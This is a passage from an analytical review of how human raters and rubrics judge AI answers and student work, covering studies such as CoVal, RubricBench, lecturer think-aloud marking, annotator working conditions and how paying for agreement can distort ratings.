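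The raters chose the better report overall, with no ties. The guidelines asked them to consider whether the report answered the question, then its usefulness, completeness and coherence, in that order of priority if they conflicted. Before starting, raters had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. The researchers encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair.

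Two raters agreed 71.4% of the time, which gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. Kappa was highest for law, at 0.503, and science and technology, at 0.476. It was lowest for the arts, at 0.348, and daily life, at 0.371. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, so the choices were harder than in a random sample.

This figure is a useful baseline for claims that rubrics improve agreement on long, open-ended answers. It is also very close to the 0.421 that Schmidt and colleagues got by deriving preferences from rubric grades, but the match may be a coincidence because search results and research reports are quite different.

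Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well a model could predict the majority verdict. This limit would be right if experts always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. But if every pair were equally difficult, the same rate of agreement would mean that each expert chose the more popular report about 83% of the time. A model that always chose that report would match the majority of three experts on about 92% of pairs. With only three votes per pair, the data fit both possibilities equally well.

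The researchers also tested whether rubrics could predict the experts' preferences, with a language model doing the scoring. A general rubric written by people picked the preferred report 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing. Rubrics written for each question by a model trained on the experts' preferences picked it 65.7% of the time. Human raters might have used the general rubric better, but a fixed list of criteria seems to leave out much of what leads experts to prefer one good report over another.

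## Criteria written by the public for contested questions

Developers who don't know what a fixed list of criteria leaves out can ask the raters. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *CoVal*, for questions on which people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier account of the same survey, adds that everyone could read English and about a third lived in the US. Each person saw up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and then rated six criteria from −10 to +10. Language models had written the answers, mostly to represent different opinions. A positive rating meant the answer should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and a number further from zero meant the person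 cared more.

Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so each has only one rating. Participants wrote them after picking a favourite answer, so some may be justifications for that choice rather than the reasons behind it.

### From 15,000 criteria to four per prompt

Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that didn't follow the instructions (such as "+1"), were unclear, or had little to do with the prompt. The models also removed criteria that were too subjective to apply or that contradicted themselves, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt. If everyone who saw a prompt got the same six criteria, at least nine of the 15.4 came from participants.

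The researchers released this full set and a much shorter one called CoVal-core. To make the short set, they used language models and human review to reword every criterion as something an answer should do, merge redundant criteria, and keep up to four for each prompt that had the highest average ratings and didn't conflict. About 95% of prompts ended up with four.

In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full set has nine criteria for this prompt.

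| Criterion (paraphrased) | Average rating | In the short set? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about the legal risks | Positive | Yes |
| Avoid repeating sexist stereotypes | Positive | Yes, as "challenge" them |
| Mention the business benefits of women in leadership | Positive | Yes |
| Encourage job adverts aimed only at men | Negative | Yes, as something to avoid |
| Object clearly on moral grounds | Positive | No |
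| Stay neutral, without scolding or applauding | Positive | No |
| Give examples of successful women leaders | Positive | No |
| Help, as long as the advice is legal | Negative | No |
| Suggest paying men more | Negative | No |

The criteria for a moral objection and a neutral tone both had positive average ratings, but an answer can hardly satisfy both. The short set keeps neither, so it drops the views of people who wanted the chatbot to condemn the manager and of people who wanted it not to judge. It also drops the views of people who wanted the chatbot to give the requested legal advice, because that criterion had a negative average rating.

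An answer could meet all four remaining criteria with or without a moral objection. Raters might well agree about whether an answer meets them, but only because the list leaves out the main point of dispute. The reworded criterion is also stricter than the original, since an answer that never mentions the stereotype avoids repeating it but doesn't challenge it. The criterion about successful women may explain the change, since its author wanted the examples to dispel outdated ideas.

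Reducing the criteria to a short set favored one side more clearly for a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One original criterion was that the model should stick to economics and avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, while others called for Islamic context or an assessment of the effects on women. The short set leaves out religion but requires the answer to mention gender equality, which goes against the wishes of people who wanted only the economics.

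### Turning criteria into a score

To score an answer against the full set, Hitzig and colleagues calculate a contribution for each criterion,

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4),

then add up the contributions of the criteria that the answer meets and divide by the highest total that any answer could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but not much more. Sixteen raters count only twice as much as one.

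Suppose the hiring prompt had just three criteria, with these invented ratings:

| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution | Contribution with a square root instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about the legal risks | +8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Stay neutral | +3 | 16 | 6 | 12 |
| Name a successful woman leader | +9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Highest possible total | | | 31 | 53 |

Answer A gives the legal warning and names a leader, but scolds the manager. Answer B gives the warning in a neutral tone and names nobody. A scores 25/31, or 0.81, and B scores 22/31, or 0.71, so A wins because one enthusiastic participant outweighs sixteen with a mild preference. With a square root instead of the fourth root, the same ratings would give A 0.77 and B 0.83, and B would win.

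Averaging also hides disagreement between raters, as a reward model does. If half of the raters give a criterion +10 and the other half give it −10, it contributes nothing. Here, though, anyone can find the split in the individual ratings.

An answer's score on the short set is the share of criteria it meets. This gives every surviving criterion the same weight, however strongly people felt about it.

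The rule for combining criteria into a score can matter even when nobody disputes the criteria. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, scored language models on business-school cases with checklists based on instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit, but met every criterion on only 49.6% of questions. The gap between the best and worst of three models was 6.8 percentage points with partial credit and 17.6 when an answer had to meet every criterion.

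### Predicting people's choices

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues returned to 140 of the prompts with 982 people. Of these, 685 had taken part in the first survey and 297 were newcomers from 31 countries. Each person ranked three answers to a prompt:

- the crowd's favourite from the first survey
- a version of it that a model had rewritten up to three times, adding one criterion each time
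- a version with the same number of rewrites, aimed only at making it more helpful and clear

Both returning participants and newcomers preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, with both the full and short sets. The newcomers' result is more impressive because they had no part in writing the criteria. When two answers had nearly equal scores, the scores predicted raters' preferences only slightly better than chance, but predictions improved as the gap grew.

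Sixty per cent sounds low, but no single score can match raters who disagree with each other. Hitzig and colleagues therefore compare it with how often two raters chose the same winner. A rough estimate of that rate follows from another of their results, which is that the scores matched the crowd's overall order on about 75% of pairs. Suppose that in every pair, the same share of raters, q, prefers the more popular answer. The chance that a rater's choice matches the score is then

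0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q.

If this is 61%, q is 0.72, and two raters would agree about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). The scores would then predict a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice does. Even a score that always picked the more popular answer would be right only 72% of the time. The estimate is crude, since some pairs surely divided people more than others.

The 75% figure is higher because it compares the scores with everyone's average ranking, so the minority's choices no longer count as mismatches, much as with the lawyers' pooled preferences.

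The choice of answers may have helped too. If people preferred both rewrites to the original, and rewriting also raised the scores, then the scores would match people's preferences on two of the three pairs without distinguishing between the rewrites. Guessing on the third pair would bring the average to 83%, above the 75% observed. That result is therefore weak evidence that the crowd's criteria capture anything beyond general polish. Separate results for the pair of rewrites would be a better test.

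The scores did worse on the four original answers, matching the crowd's order on 61% of pairs with the full set of criteria and 58% with the short one, even though the people who ranked those answers had also supplied the criteria. The original answers' scores were also further apart, which should have made prediction easier. One possible reason is that the original answers took different stances, while the three later ones all derived from the crowd's favourite. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two results are hard to compare, but the lower figures are probably the better guide to how accurately written criteria predict choices between opposing views.

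The same point applies to dropping criteria. In the second study, the full and short sets ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, which suggests that little was lost by shortening the set. But a criterion about whether to take a stance can't affect the order much when all the answers take roughly the same stance.

In both surveys, people ranked answers by their own preferences rather than by the criteria, so the results don't show whether using the rubrics would make raters agree more. To find out, researchers could give the short set to a random half of the raters and compare agreement within each half.

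### Who chooses the weights

Written criteria do make disagreements easier to locate. In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short set for this prompt asks the answer to:

- encourage the parent to express unconditional love
- keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions
- affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones
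- include conversation starters and a short script

One version of GPT-5 met all four criteria, and another met only the second and third. Hitzig and colleagues point out that anyone who objects to a criterion can remove it and see whether the ranking changes. Without the criterion about unconditional love, the first version still wins, three out of three against two out of three. If the criterion about the script is removed too, the versions tie. A reward model that gives only a single number wouldn't allow this check.

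The list also seems to contain a conflict that the reduction should have removed. It's hard to affirm that two kinds of relationship are morally equal without expressing an opinion, yet both models got credit for affirming this and for not expressing an opinion. Whether two criteria are compatible is a matter of judgement, and people with different values may judge it differently.

Someone has to decide which criteria should count, whether by following the majority, protecting strongly held minority views or leaving out whatever is disputed. The ratings can't settle this, for the same reason that agreement couldn't settle how much accuracy should count against brevity. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single correct way to combine preferences. For prompts that people disagree about, they recommend reporting results under different weightings or for different groups.

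OpenAI made such choices when it used the survey to revise its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. After an internal review, it adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. A review was sensible, partly because participants judged one prompt at a time and had no reason to consider whether a permissive rule might help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. But the company still decided which of the public's preferences would count.

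### Who writes the rubric

Who writes a rubric can also affect which answer wins. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write two to ten yes/no criteria for each request. Two people and Gemini, Google's language model, chose the better answer in a random sample of 100 pairs, using either the experts' rubrics or rubrics written by Gemini.

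| Accuracy | Rubrics written by experts | Rubrics written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini as the rater | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Changing who wrote the rubric made a much bigger difference than changing who used it. The gap of 31 percentage points for human raters is too large to be chance, even with only 100 pairs. But nobody tested the two human raters without a rubric, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from good rubrics helping them and how much from bad ones misleading them. Zhang and colleagues did test seven language models without rubrics. The models' accuracy was 39–57%, compared with 47–60% using their own rubrics and 73–85% using the experts'.

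Accuracy here means matching a reference label that marks one answer as preferred. The answer pairs came from three existing datasets, and Zhang and colleagues seem to have kept the original labels. The experts also drafted their criteria from the request alone. Both points make it less likely that the experts fitted their rubrics to the labels.

But other parts of the design probably favoured the experts. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs that would mislead a superficial judge, including many in which the rejected answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. A rubric that rewards thoroughness will often give the wrong answer the higher score in such pairs, even if it works well on ordinary ones. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents another method for generating rubrics, likewise attributes the low scores of every automated method on this benchmark to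 its deliberately difficult examples.

The experts' rubrics also went through more editing. Two people drafted criteria independently, and a senior reviewer kept only those that reflected a consensus. The team then spot-checked some of the rubrics against other answers to make sure they separated good answers from bad ones. The model's rubrics had no such checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a human author.

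Some errors in the model-written rubrics are obvious. For example, one user asked for code to convert every possible SQL database query into another format. The experts' rubric required the answer to state that this was unrealistic, while the model's rubric called for particular software libraries and favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query.

Other cases depend more on what the rubric's author considers a good answer. One user asked only, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The experts' rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the interest rate and penalised one that calculated the savings with an assumed 3% rate. The model's rubric did the opposite. Many users would probably be happy with the calculation if the answer stated the assumption clearly. Unclear requests were also a common cause of disagreement among chatbot raters, and here the rubric's author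 settles the disagreement before any rater sees the answers.

Zhang and colleagues also compared criteria from five automated methods directly with the experts' criteria. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and most of the criteria they generated matched none of the experts'. The researchers call the unmatched ones hallucinations, but some may be reasonable criteria that the experts didn't think of or didn't agree on.

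A later result suggests that a rubric's quality depends more on evidence of what people prefer than on having a human author. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model compared pairs of answers for which human preferences were known and proposed criteria that distinguished the preferred answer from the other. The method collects these criteria in a bank, learns a weight for each, and picks six for each new request without seeing the answers. With the same model as judge, accuracy on RubricBench was 59.0% with the judge's own rubrics, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with the experts' rubrics.

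The learned criteria still did worse on safety, at 83.8% compared with 92.5%, but only about 80 of the pairs concern safety, so the difference is around seven answers.

The training preferences came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the three sources of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, so the method couldn't memorise the answers, but it could still learn the standards of the people who labelled some of the test pairs. That is useful to a developer who wants to reproduce those raters' judgements, but the same criteria might do much worse with raters who have different norms.

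## Acceptance of criteria by academic peers and by paid raters

A rubric can settle a disagreement only if raters use it to reach their verdicts. Raters who think the criteria are wrong may ignore them, or decide on a verdict first and then enter scores to match. Rater acceptance means that raters regard the criteria as legitimate and actually judge by them. Researchers have observed university teachers working with criteria, so there is some direct evidence of how far teachers accept them. For paid raters, there is much better evidence about working conditions than about how those conditions affect the ratings.

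### How lecturers use criteria while marking

In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while marking two essays or similar assignments each. Six taught on teacher-training courses, and the rest taught history, English literature, business or performing arts.

Nearly all the lecturers reached an overall judgement, and none appeared to mark separate elements and combine the marks. Some put the essay in a broad grade band early on, kept checking whether the band was right, and then chose an exact mark. Others went straight from the band to the mark. Seven mentioned criteria, mostly after forming a view. One lecturer, for example, had decided that an essay was "certainly in the 60s" and then turned to a grid of criteria to see whether it might be a 70.

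Bloxham and colleagues think the lecturers mostly used criteria to refine a hunch rather than to cynically disguise it. But some seemed to have already decided on a grade and to be looking for wording to justify it.

Lecturers who consulted the criteria didn't always agree with them. One thought they set the standard for upper-second-class work far too low. Another gave a student some credit for a good paragraph on something outside the criteria. Two-thirds of the lecturers also judged an assignment partly by comparing it with other students' work, although marking against fixed criteria should make such comparisons unnecessary.

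Only six lecturers physically used written criteria to decide grades, and five of them were teacher educators. These five may have picked up the habit in schools or been responding to inspections of teacher training.

The lecturers were a small group of volunteers who knew they were being recorded, which may have made them consult the criteria more than usual. But lecturers who knew the criteria by heart could have applied them without saying so. The study also didn't measure agreement, so it can't show whether the lecturers who used criteria gave more similar marks.

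Raters who decide on an overall verdict first can then score each criterion to match it, which has a similar result to a halo effect. Bloxham and colleagues cite earlier research by Grainger, Purnell and Zipf in which staff marked this way. A developer who collected such scores would pay for ratings on every criterion but get little more information than a holistic rating provides.

In *‘You can see the quality in front of your eyes’*, however, Bloxham cites later research in which some lecturers did use written criteria, and suggests that these criteria may now be helping to form lecturers' private standards.

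### A workshop that didn't raise agreement

Calibration workshops are supposed to bring those private standards together. Williams (2018), in *Norming at Scale*, tested one with ten part-time instructors at a private, for-profit US university, who all had careers in health care and earned $25 an hour for taking part. They scored four student memos on a nine-criterion rubric, attended a two-hour online session, spent about another hour scoring and discussing papers on a website, and then scored four different memos.

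| Criterion | Reliability before | Reliability after |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction of problem and solution | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Analysis of the solution | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Analysis of its implementation | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Leadership style | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Leader's role in conflict | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Leader's role in workgroups | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Conclusion and next steps | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Writing | 0.34 | 0.20 |
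| Citations | 0.25 | 0.61 |

These figures are intraclass correlations. Four rose and five fell, and the average dropped from 0.39 to 0.35. But each round had only four memos, so the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.61, for example, ran from 0.26 to 0.96. The −0.01 may only mean that the last four memos had equally good conclusions, because reliability depends on how much the work differs. The experiment had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that such workshops fail in general.

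To earn the top score on each of the first six criteria, a student had to offer something "unique", and in their discussions the instructors never agreed on what that meant. One admitted that she would probably give the top score "nine times out of ten" because she couldn't explain to a student why a perspective wasn't unique enough. The citations criterion, which mostly required instructors to count citations and check their format, had the largest gain.

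Instructors could suggest changes to the rubric but couldn't make them, so the same troublesome word was still in the rubric when they scored the second set of memos. In the medical exam that Reddy and Andrade described, disagreement between raters fell steeply after examiners doubled the training, but those examiners were also revising the rubric. Although the two cases differ in many other ways, they fit the idea that discussion helps more when it can lead to better criteria.

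### What acceptance seems to depend on

People may accept criteria because they helped write them. For example, the three Swedish teachers who agreed well on medical theses ran the course together. But joint authorship can also make criteria vaguer. Bloxham describes Moss and Schutz's argument that committees under time pressure tend to settle on general wording that hides their differences. Each person can then read their own standard into the criteria, which increases acceptance without increasing agreement.

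Discussion may help because lecturers learn their standards from colleagues and from students' work more than from documents. Bloxham and colleagues recommend "talking more rather than writing more". However, *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (2016) concludes that some variability is inevitable because the judgements are so complex and intuitive, although sharing standards may bring lecturers closer to agreement. Discussion can also bring one group into agreement while moving it away from other groups, as it did with the NIH panels.

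Academics also want room for their own judgement. When one arts and education faculty made a rubric compulsory in every unit, arguments for quality and efficiency conflicted with concerns about academic freedom, creative practice and Indigenous perspectives, among others.

Panadero and Jonsson collected 93 critical passages about rubrics from 27 publications and found that few such objections rested on direct or strong evidence. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and many seemed to assume that rubrics are only for high-stakes grading. But acceptance depends on what raters believe, and a lecturer who thinks a rubric is too restrictive will probably use it grudgingly, even if the research suggests otherwise.

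These conditions can reduce agreement, because academics who have room for judgement can apply different standards, and general wording gives them more room. None of these researchers randomly assigned which academics had a say in the criteria, so the three conditions are inferences from interviews, observation and theory, and nobody has measured how much each one matters.

### How instructions reach paid raters

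Paid raters usually get their criteria from a client they never meet. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang studied this arrangement in 2019 at two image-labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They also interviewed managers at other labelling companies and staff at a computer vision company in Berlin.

Annotators at both companies were more likely to settle doubts about labels by asking someone above them than by discussing them with each other. In Buenos Aires, an annotator asked a reviewer, who could ask a team leader, who could ask the quality department, which could ask the client. When Miceli and colleagues asked what quality meant, people at both companies and at the larger firms gave much the same answer, which was doing what the client expects.

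A possible client asked the Buenos Aires team to count and classify vehicles at a petrol station. Even though the client let the team invent the categories, the annotators focused on what the client wanted rather than relying on their own judgement. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the quality analyst explained. This was good business sense because the company was competing for a contract, but it's a poor way to find out what annotators think.

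Miceli and colleagues also found that most workers didn't feel anyone was imposing labels on them. They generally considered the labels obvious, and several found the work easier with clear instructions and fewer categories. Rating a chatbot's answer usually leaves more room for interpretation than outlining a damaged car door, so these workers' comfort with instructions may not fully extend to chatbot raters.

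Some newer jobs give workers more say over the criteria. A feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows "Katya", a writer hired through Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. She and several hundred others wrote prompts for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Other workers then reviewed the results.

Some paid workers, unlike the image labellers, do write criteria. But Katya never learned who the client was or what the project was for. The project stopped without warning two days after she started, and within days a supervisor announced that it was over. Writing criteria for a few days probably doesn't create the same commitment as running a course for years.

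### Pay, time limits and changing instructions

The most detailed recent figures on US raters come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America. The union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 people who train and test AI systems and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median time with their current employer was one year.

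| Survey answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Employer's performance metrics are completely clear | 14% |
| Training was highly effective | 15% |
| Never assigned tasks without adequate training | 13% |
| Must meet average time targets | 69% |
| Has experienced a suspension | 31% |
| More than three years with current employer | 21% |

The union campaigns for these workers, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for the whole industry, but they show that these conditions exist.

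Time limits could affect ratings directly. More than half of the workers with time targets told CWA that the targets were often too short for accurate work. A former worker for Outlier, a rating platform, described having five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. The physicians who rated medical answers spent almost as long on much shorter ones. Rushing can also inflate agreement if raters all resort to judging answers by their length. Some workers skip tasks when the target is too short, so the hardest items may go to whoever is willing to rush them.

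Instructions can also change during a project. A fact checker in Florida complained of three or four revisions in a row. If researchers pool ratings made under different versions, two raters who both followed their instructions can appear to disagree.

Lecturers' standards develop partly through feedback from moderators and external examiners. Rejecting a paid rater's work penalises the rater, but it can teach them the standard only if someone explains what was wrong. Several people interviewed for the CWA report said they received no explanation.

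These accounts are direct evidence of working conditions. The effects on agreement are inferences, since the survey didn't collect any ratings.

### Raters who use AI

Some raters save time by asking another AI. Andrew Lauzon, a rater who worked on Google's models for the contractor GlobalLogic, described the instructions for topics raters knew nothing about as "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes".

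There are better figures for written answers than for ratings. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

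Of the 44, 17 had rejected such work, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld payment. They mostly relied on clues such as writing style and speed. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that these clues are unreliable, so some of the penalised workers may have written their own answers. Copied ratings would be even harder to spot, because numerical scores have no writing style to examine.

Copying could make a rubric look more reliable than it is. Suppose two raters choosing between two answers would agree with each other 60% of the time, and would each agree with a chatbot's choice 60% of the time. If each rater has a 50% chance of copying the chatbot on any item, both copy it on a quarter of items and always match. On the other items they still agree 60% of the time. Overall agreement rises to

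0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%.

With chance agreement at 50%, kappa doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, although the ratings contain less human judgement than before.

### Following a rule without accepting it

Raters can comply with criteria they don't accept. Compliance may be enough when a developer only wants raters to apply a policy, as in prescriptive labelling of hate speech. Acceptance matters more when a criterion requires judgement or when nobody checks their work.

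One project in Sofia shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Annotators sorted photographs of faces into seven ethnic groups, such as Caucasian, Korean and Latino, without definitions of the groups. They told Miceli and colleagues that the task was easy, and the annotator who managed the project couldn't remember anyone asking a question about it.

Miceli and colleagues observed a lack of questions from workers and inferred that the workers had come to see the client's categories as natural. The annotators may also have found most of the faces easy to classify, or doubted that questions would be welcome. Many were refugees being interviewed in a second or third language, so the interviews may have missed their reservations.

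Lecturers can also comply with criteria they don't accept. They can judge an essay by their own standard and still submit a completed grid that satisfies the university. Paid raters are more likely to change the verdict itself, because the client checks it.

To distinguish compliance from acceptance, researchers could give raters cases that the criteria don't fully cover, and tell half of them that nobody will check the results. Raters who accept the criteria should apply them to these cases in much the same way whether or not they expect to be checked.

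### Filling gaps in the criteria

Academics often have to judge things that a rubric leaves out. In *Tacit Knowledge and a Mysterious Code*, McGrath and Donaghue (2025) examined 50 rubrics from a British university and found that only 19 had a separate criterion for academic writing. Lecturers can still judge writing because they have spent years learning what their discipline expects, even if they can't easily explain it.

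Paid raters may have no comparable experience to draw on. A rater whose job lasts a year and whose projects last a few days has little time to absorb a standard from colleagues. One GlobalLogic worker had become skilled at judging the accuracy and tone of chatbot answers, and enjoyed it, but the company changed her tasks without warning, and they now differ every day.

However, shared academic practice is a less dependable guide than this contrast implies. McGrath and Donaghue cite research in which economics tutors valued logical development and engineering tutors valued succinctness. Even within a field, grant reviewers often disagree. Academics in one department may agree on how to fill gaps in written criteria, while those in another fill them differently.

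A client can sometimes get more consistent labels by giving every rater the same answer to a question. In Sofia, the project manager answered annotators' questions on a Slack channel and held "alignment meetings" with those whose labels were inconsistent. Raters don't need a shared tradition if they all hear the same ruling, but when questions go through separate managers and the answers come back privately, each team can end up with its own version of the rule.

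Researchers have observed that paid raters work short jobs and take their questions to superiors. The claim that a lack of shared practice makes these raters agree less is an inference. The Sofia case shows how an employer might prevent this problem.

### Objecting to a bad criterion

If raters can't object to a bad criterion, their agreement may hide its faults. Williams's instructors argued about "unique" and kept scoring inconsistently, which showed that something was wrong with the rubric. If the university had penalised anyone who departed from a standard interpretation, reliability might have risen, but the criterion would have been no better.

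Accounts differ on whether paid raters can object. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a dataset of human preferences, reports that one of its suppliers, Translated, has documented procedures for appealing against bad reviews and disciplinary action, and that the other, Scale AI, has specialists who handle pay disputes. Workers in the CWA report describe less recourse. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a non-expert had marked down their work. Managers then advised people to raise their average by completing more good tasks instead of appealing.

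These accounts could all be accurate, since they come from different companies and projects. They mostly concern penalties for individual workers. A rater could win back lost pay by showing that they followed the rules, and a bad rule would stay in place.

Developers can learn about bad criteria without a formal appeals process. For example, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified the HelpSteer2 guidelines when awkward cases came up. A simple option is to let raters mark a criterion as inapplicable or misleading, with no effect on their pay. This might slow them down, and some would use it to avoid difficult items, but a criterion that many raters flag independently is worth reviewing.

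### Paying raters to agree

Suppose a developer accepts a rating only if it matches one from another rater, and pays 50 cents for each accepted rating. A rater prefers the shorter of two answers but expects 70% of the others to choose the longer one. The rater can then expect to earn an average of 15 cents by answering honestly, or 35 cents by guessing what others will say.

Checking against more raters makes this worse. If the rating has to match the majority of three others, the chance that the majority prefers the longer answer is

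0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Honesty is then accepted only about 22% of the time.

Now suppose that 30% of raters really prefer the shorter answer and know they are in the minority. The table shows what happens as they start choosing the longer one. The last column is the gap between the two answers' rewards in the Bradley–Terry model.

| Minority raters who switch | Ratings for the longer answer | Agreement between two raters | Reward gap |
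|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 58% | 0.85 |
| Half | 85% | 75% | 1.73 |
| All | 100% | 100% | No finite limit |

If half of the minority switches, the reward gap doubles, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The developer sees higher agreement and may conclude that the data have improved.

This incentive follows from arithmetic, but whether it changes many ratings is an empirical question. To act on it, a rater has to know what others prefer, and people often assume that others share their tastes. Someone who likes short answers and expects most raters to like them too has no reason to misreport. The problem should be worst where the majority's taste is well known, as it might be if raters have noticed that colleagues tend to reward long, neatly formatted answers.

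Agreement checks can also encourage care when an item has a right answer. A rater who looks up a date and finds it's wrong can expect other careful raters to find the same error. Buyers do need some kind of check. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at deciding whether "they" is singular or plural, and the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers. That raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Labels from local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate.

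Many developers use agreement to decide which raters to keep, not whether to pay for each rating. OpenAI's summarisation researchers screened raters partly on agreement, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that in 2022 Anthropic's researchers banned only a few raters for very poor work and hoped that a variety of raters would be as valuable as stricter filtering.

A cut-off for overall agreement is gentler than payment for each match. Suppose a rater disagrees with the majority's taste on one item in five, with the same 30% and 70% odds as before, and matches colleagues 80% of the time on everything else. Total agreement is

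0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 70%

with honest ratings, and 78% if the rater guesses the majority. With a cut-off of 65%, the rater can afford to be honest. With a cut-off of 75%, honesty costs them the job. Workers who don't know the cut-off may play it safe, and few of those in the CWA survey found their employer's metrics completely clear.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers and concluded that workers in insecure jobs often put compliance ahead of their honest views to avoid financial penalties. It groups the papers by theme and doesn't measure how often this happens. The quality analyst in Buenos Aires admitted to guessing what a client wanted, not what other raters would say.

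A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect. Researchers could randomly assign raters to earn either a flat rate or payment for agreement, give both groups the same pairs of answers, and then ask each rater privately which answers they preferred. If payment for agreement distorts ratings, raters paid for it should give ratings that differ more from their private preferences than the flat-rate group's do, especially on matters of taste.

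### When paid raters may do better

Paid raters can sometimes follow criteria without any of the things that academics seem to want. The crowd workers who received detailed hate-speech guidelines agreed closely, although they had no part in writing them. By contrast, half of the lecturers in Bloxham and colleagues' study didn't physically use written criteria to decide on grades. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but people may find it easier to apply someone else's standard when they don't see the judgement as part of their professional identity.

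Paid rating isn't always insecure, either. For *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of preferences about text and images, researchers in Beijing employed 30 full-time raters, who worked eight hours a day, Monday to Friday, and earned an estimated $8.56 to $10.23 an hour, more than twice the local minimum wage. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes research in which only about 8% of European data workers relied on the work as their main income. In the CWA survey, 45% had no other job. Raters with other income can probably risk an unpopular verdict more easily, though this is another inference.

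Hired professionals may be in a stronger position still. Recruiters have offered lawyers $400 an hour to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But in early December 2026, median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a commercial tracker of job adverts. The jobs may not be equivalent, and workers don't always receive the advertised pay.

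Physicians and lawyers also share years of training, which can fill some of the gaps in a rubric, but the physicians who rated medical answers still disagreed about risk disclosure. Professionals may accept demanding procedures, since those physicians found rating individual sentences less frustrating despite the extra effort.

But professional norms can conflict with a client's criteria. A lawyer may think that a responsible answer needs a warning, while the rubric deducts points for caution. A rater with a career elsewhere can object or leave more easily than one who needs the next task to pay the rent. Such a rater might instead judge the answer by their own standard and then fill in the rubric to match, as many lecturers do.
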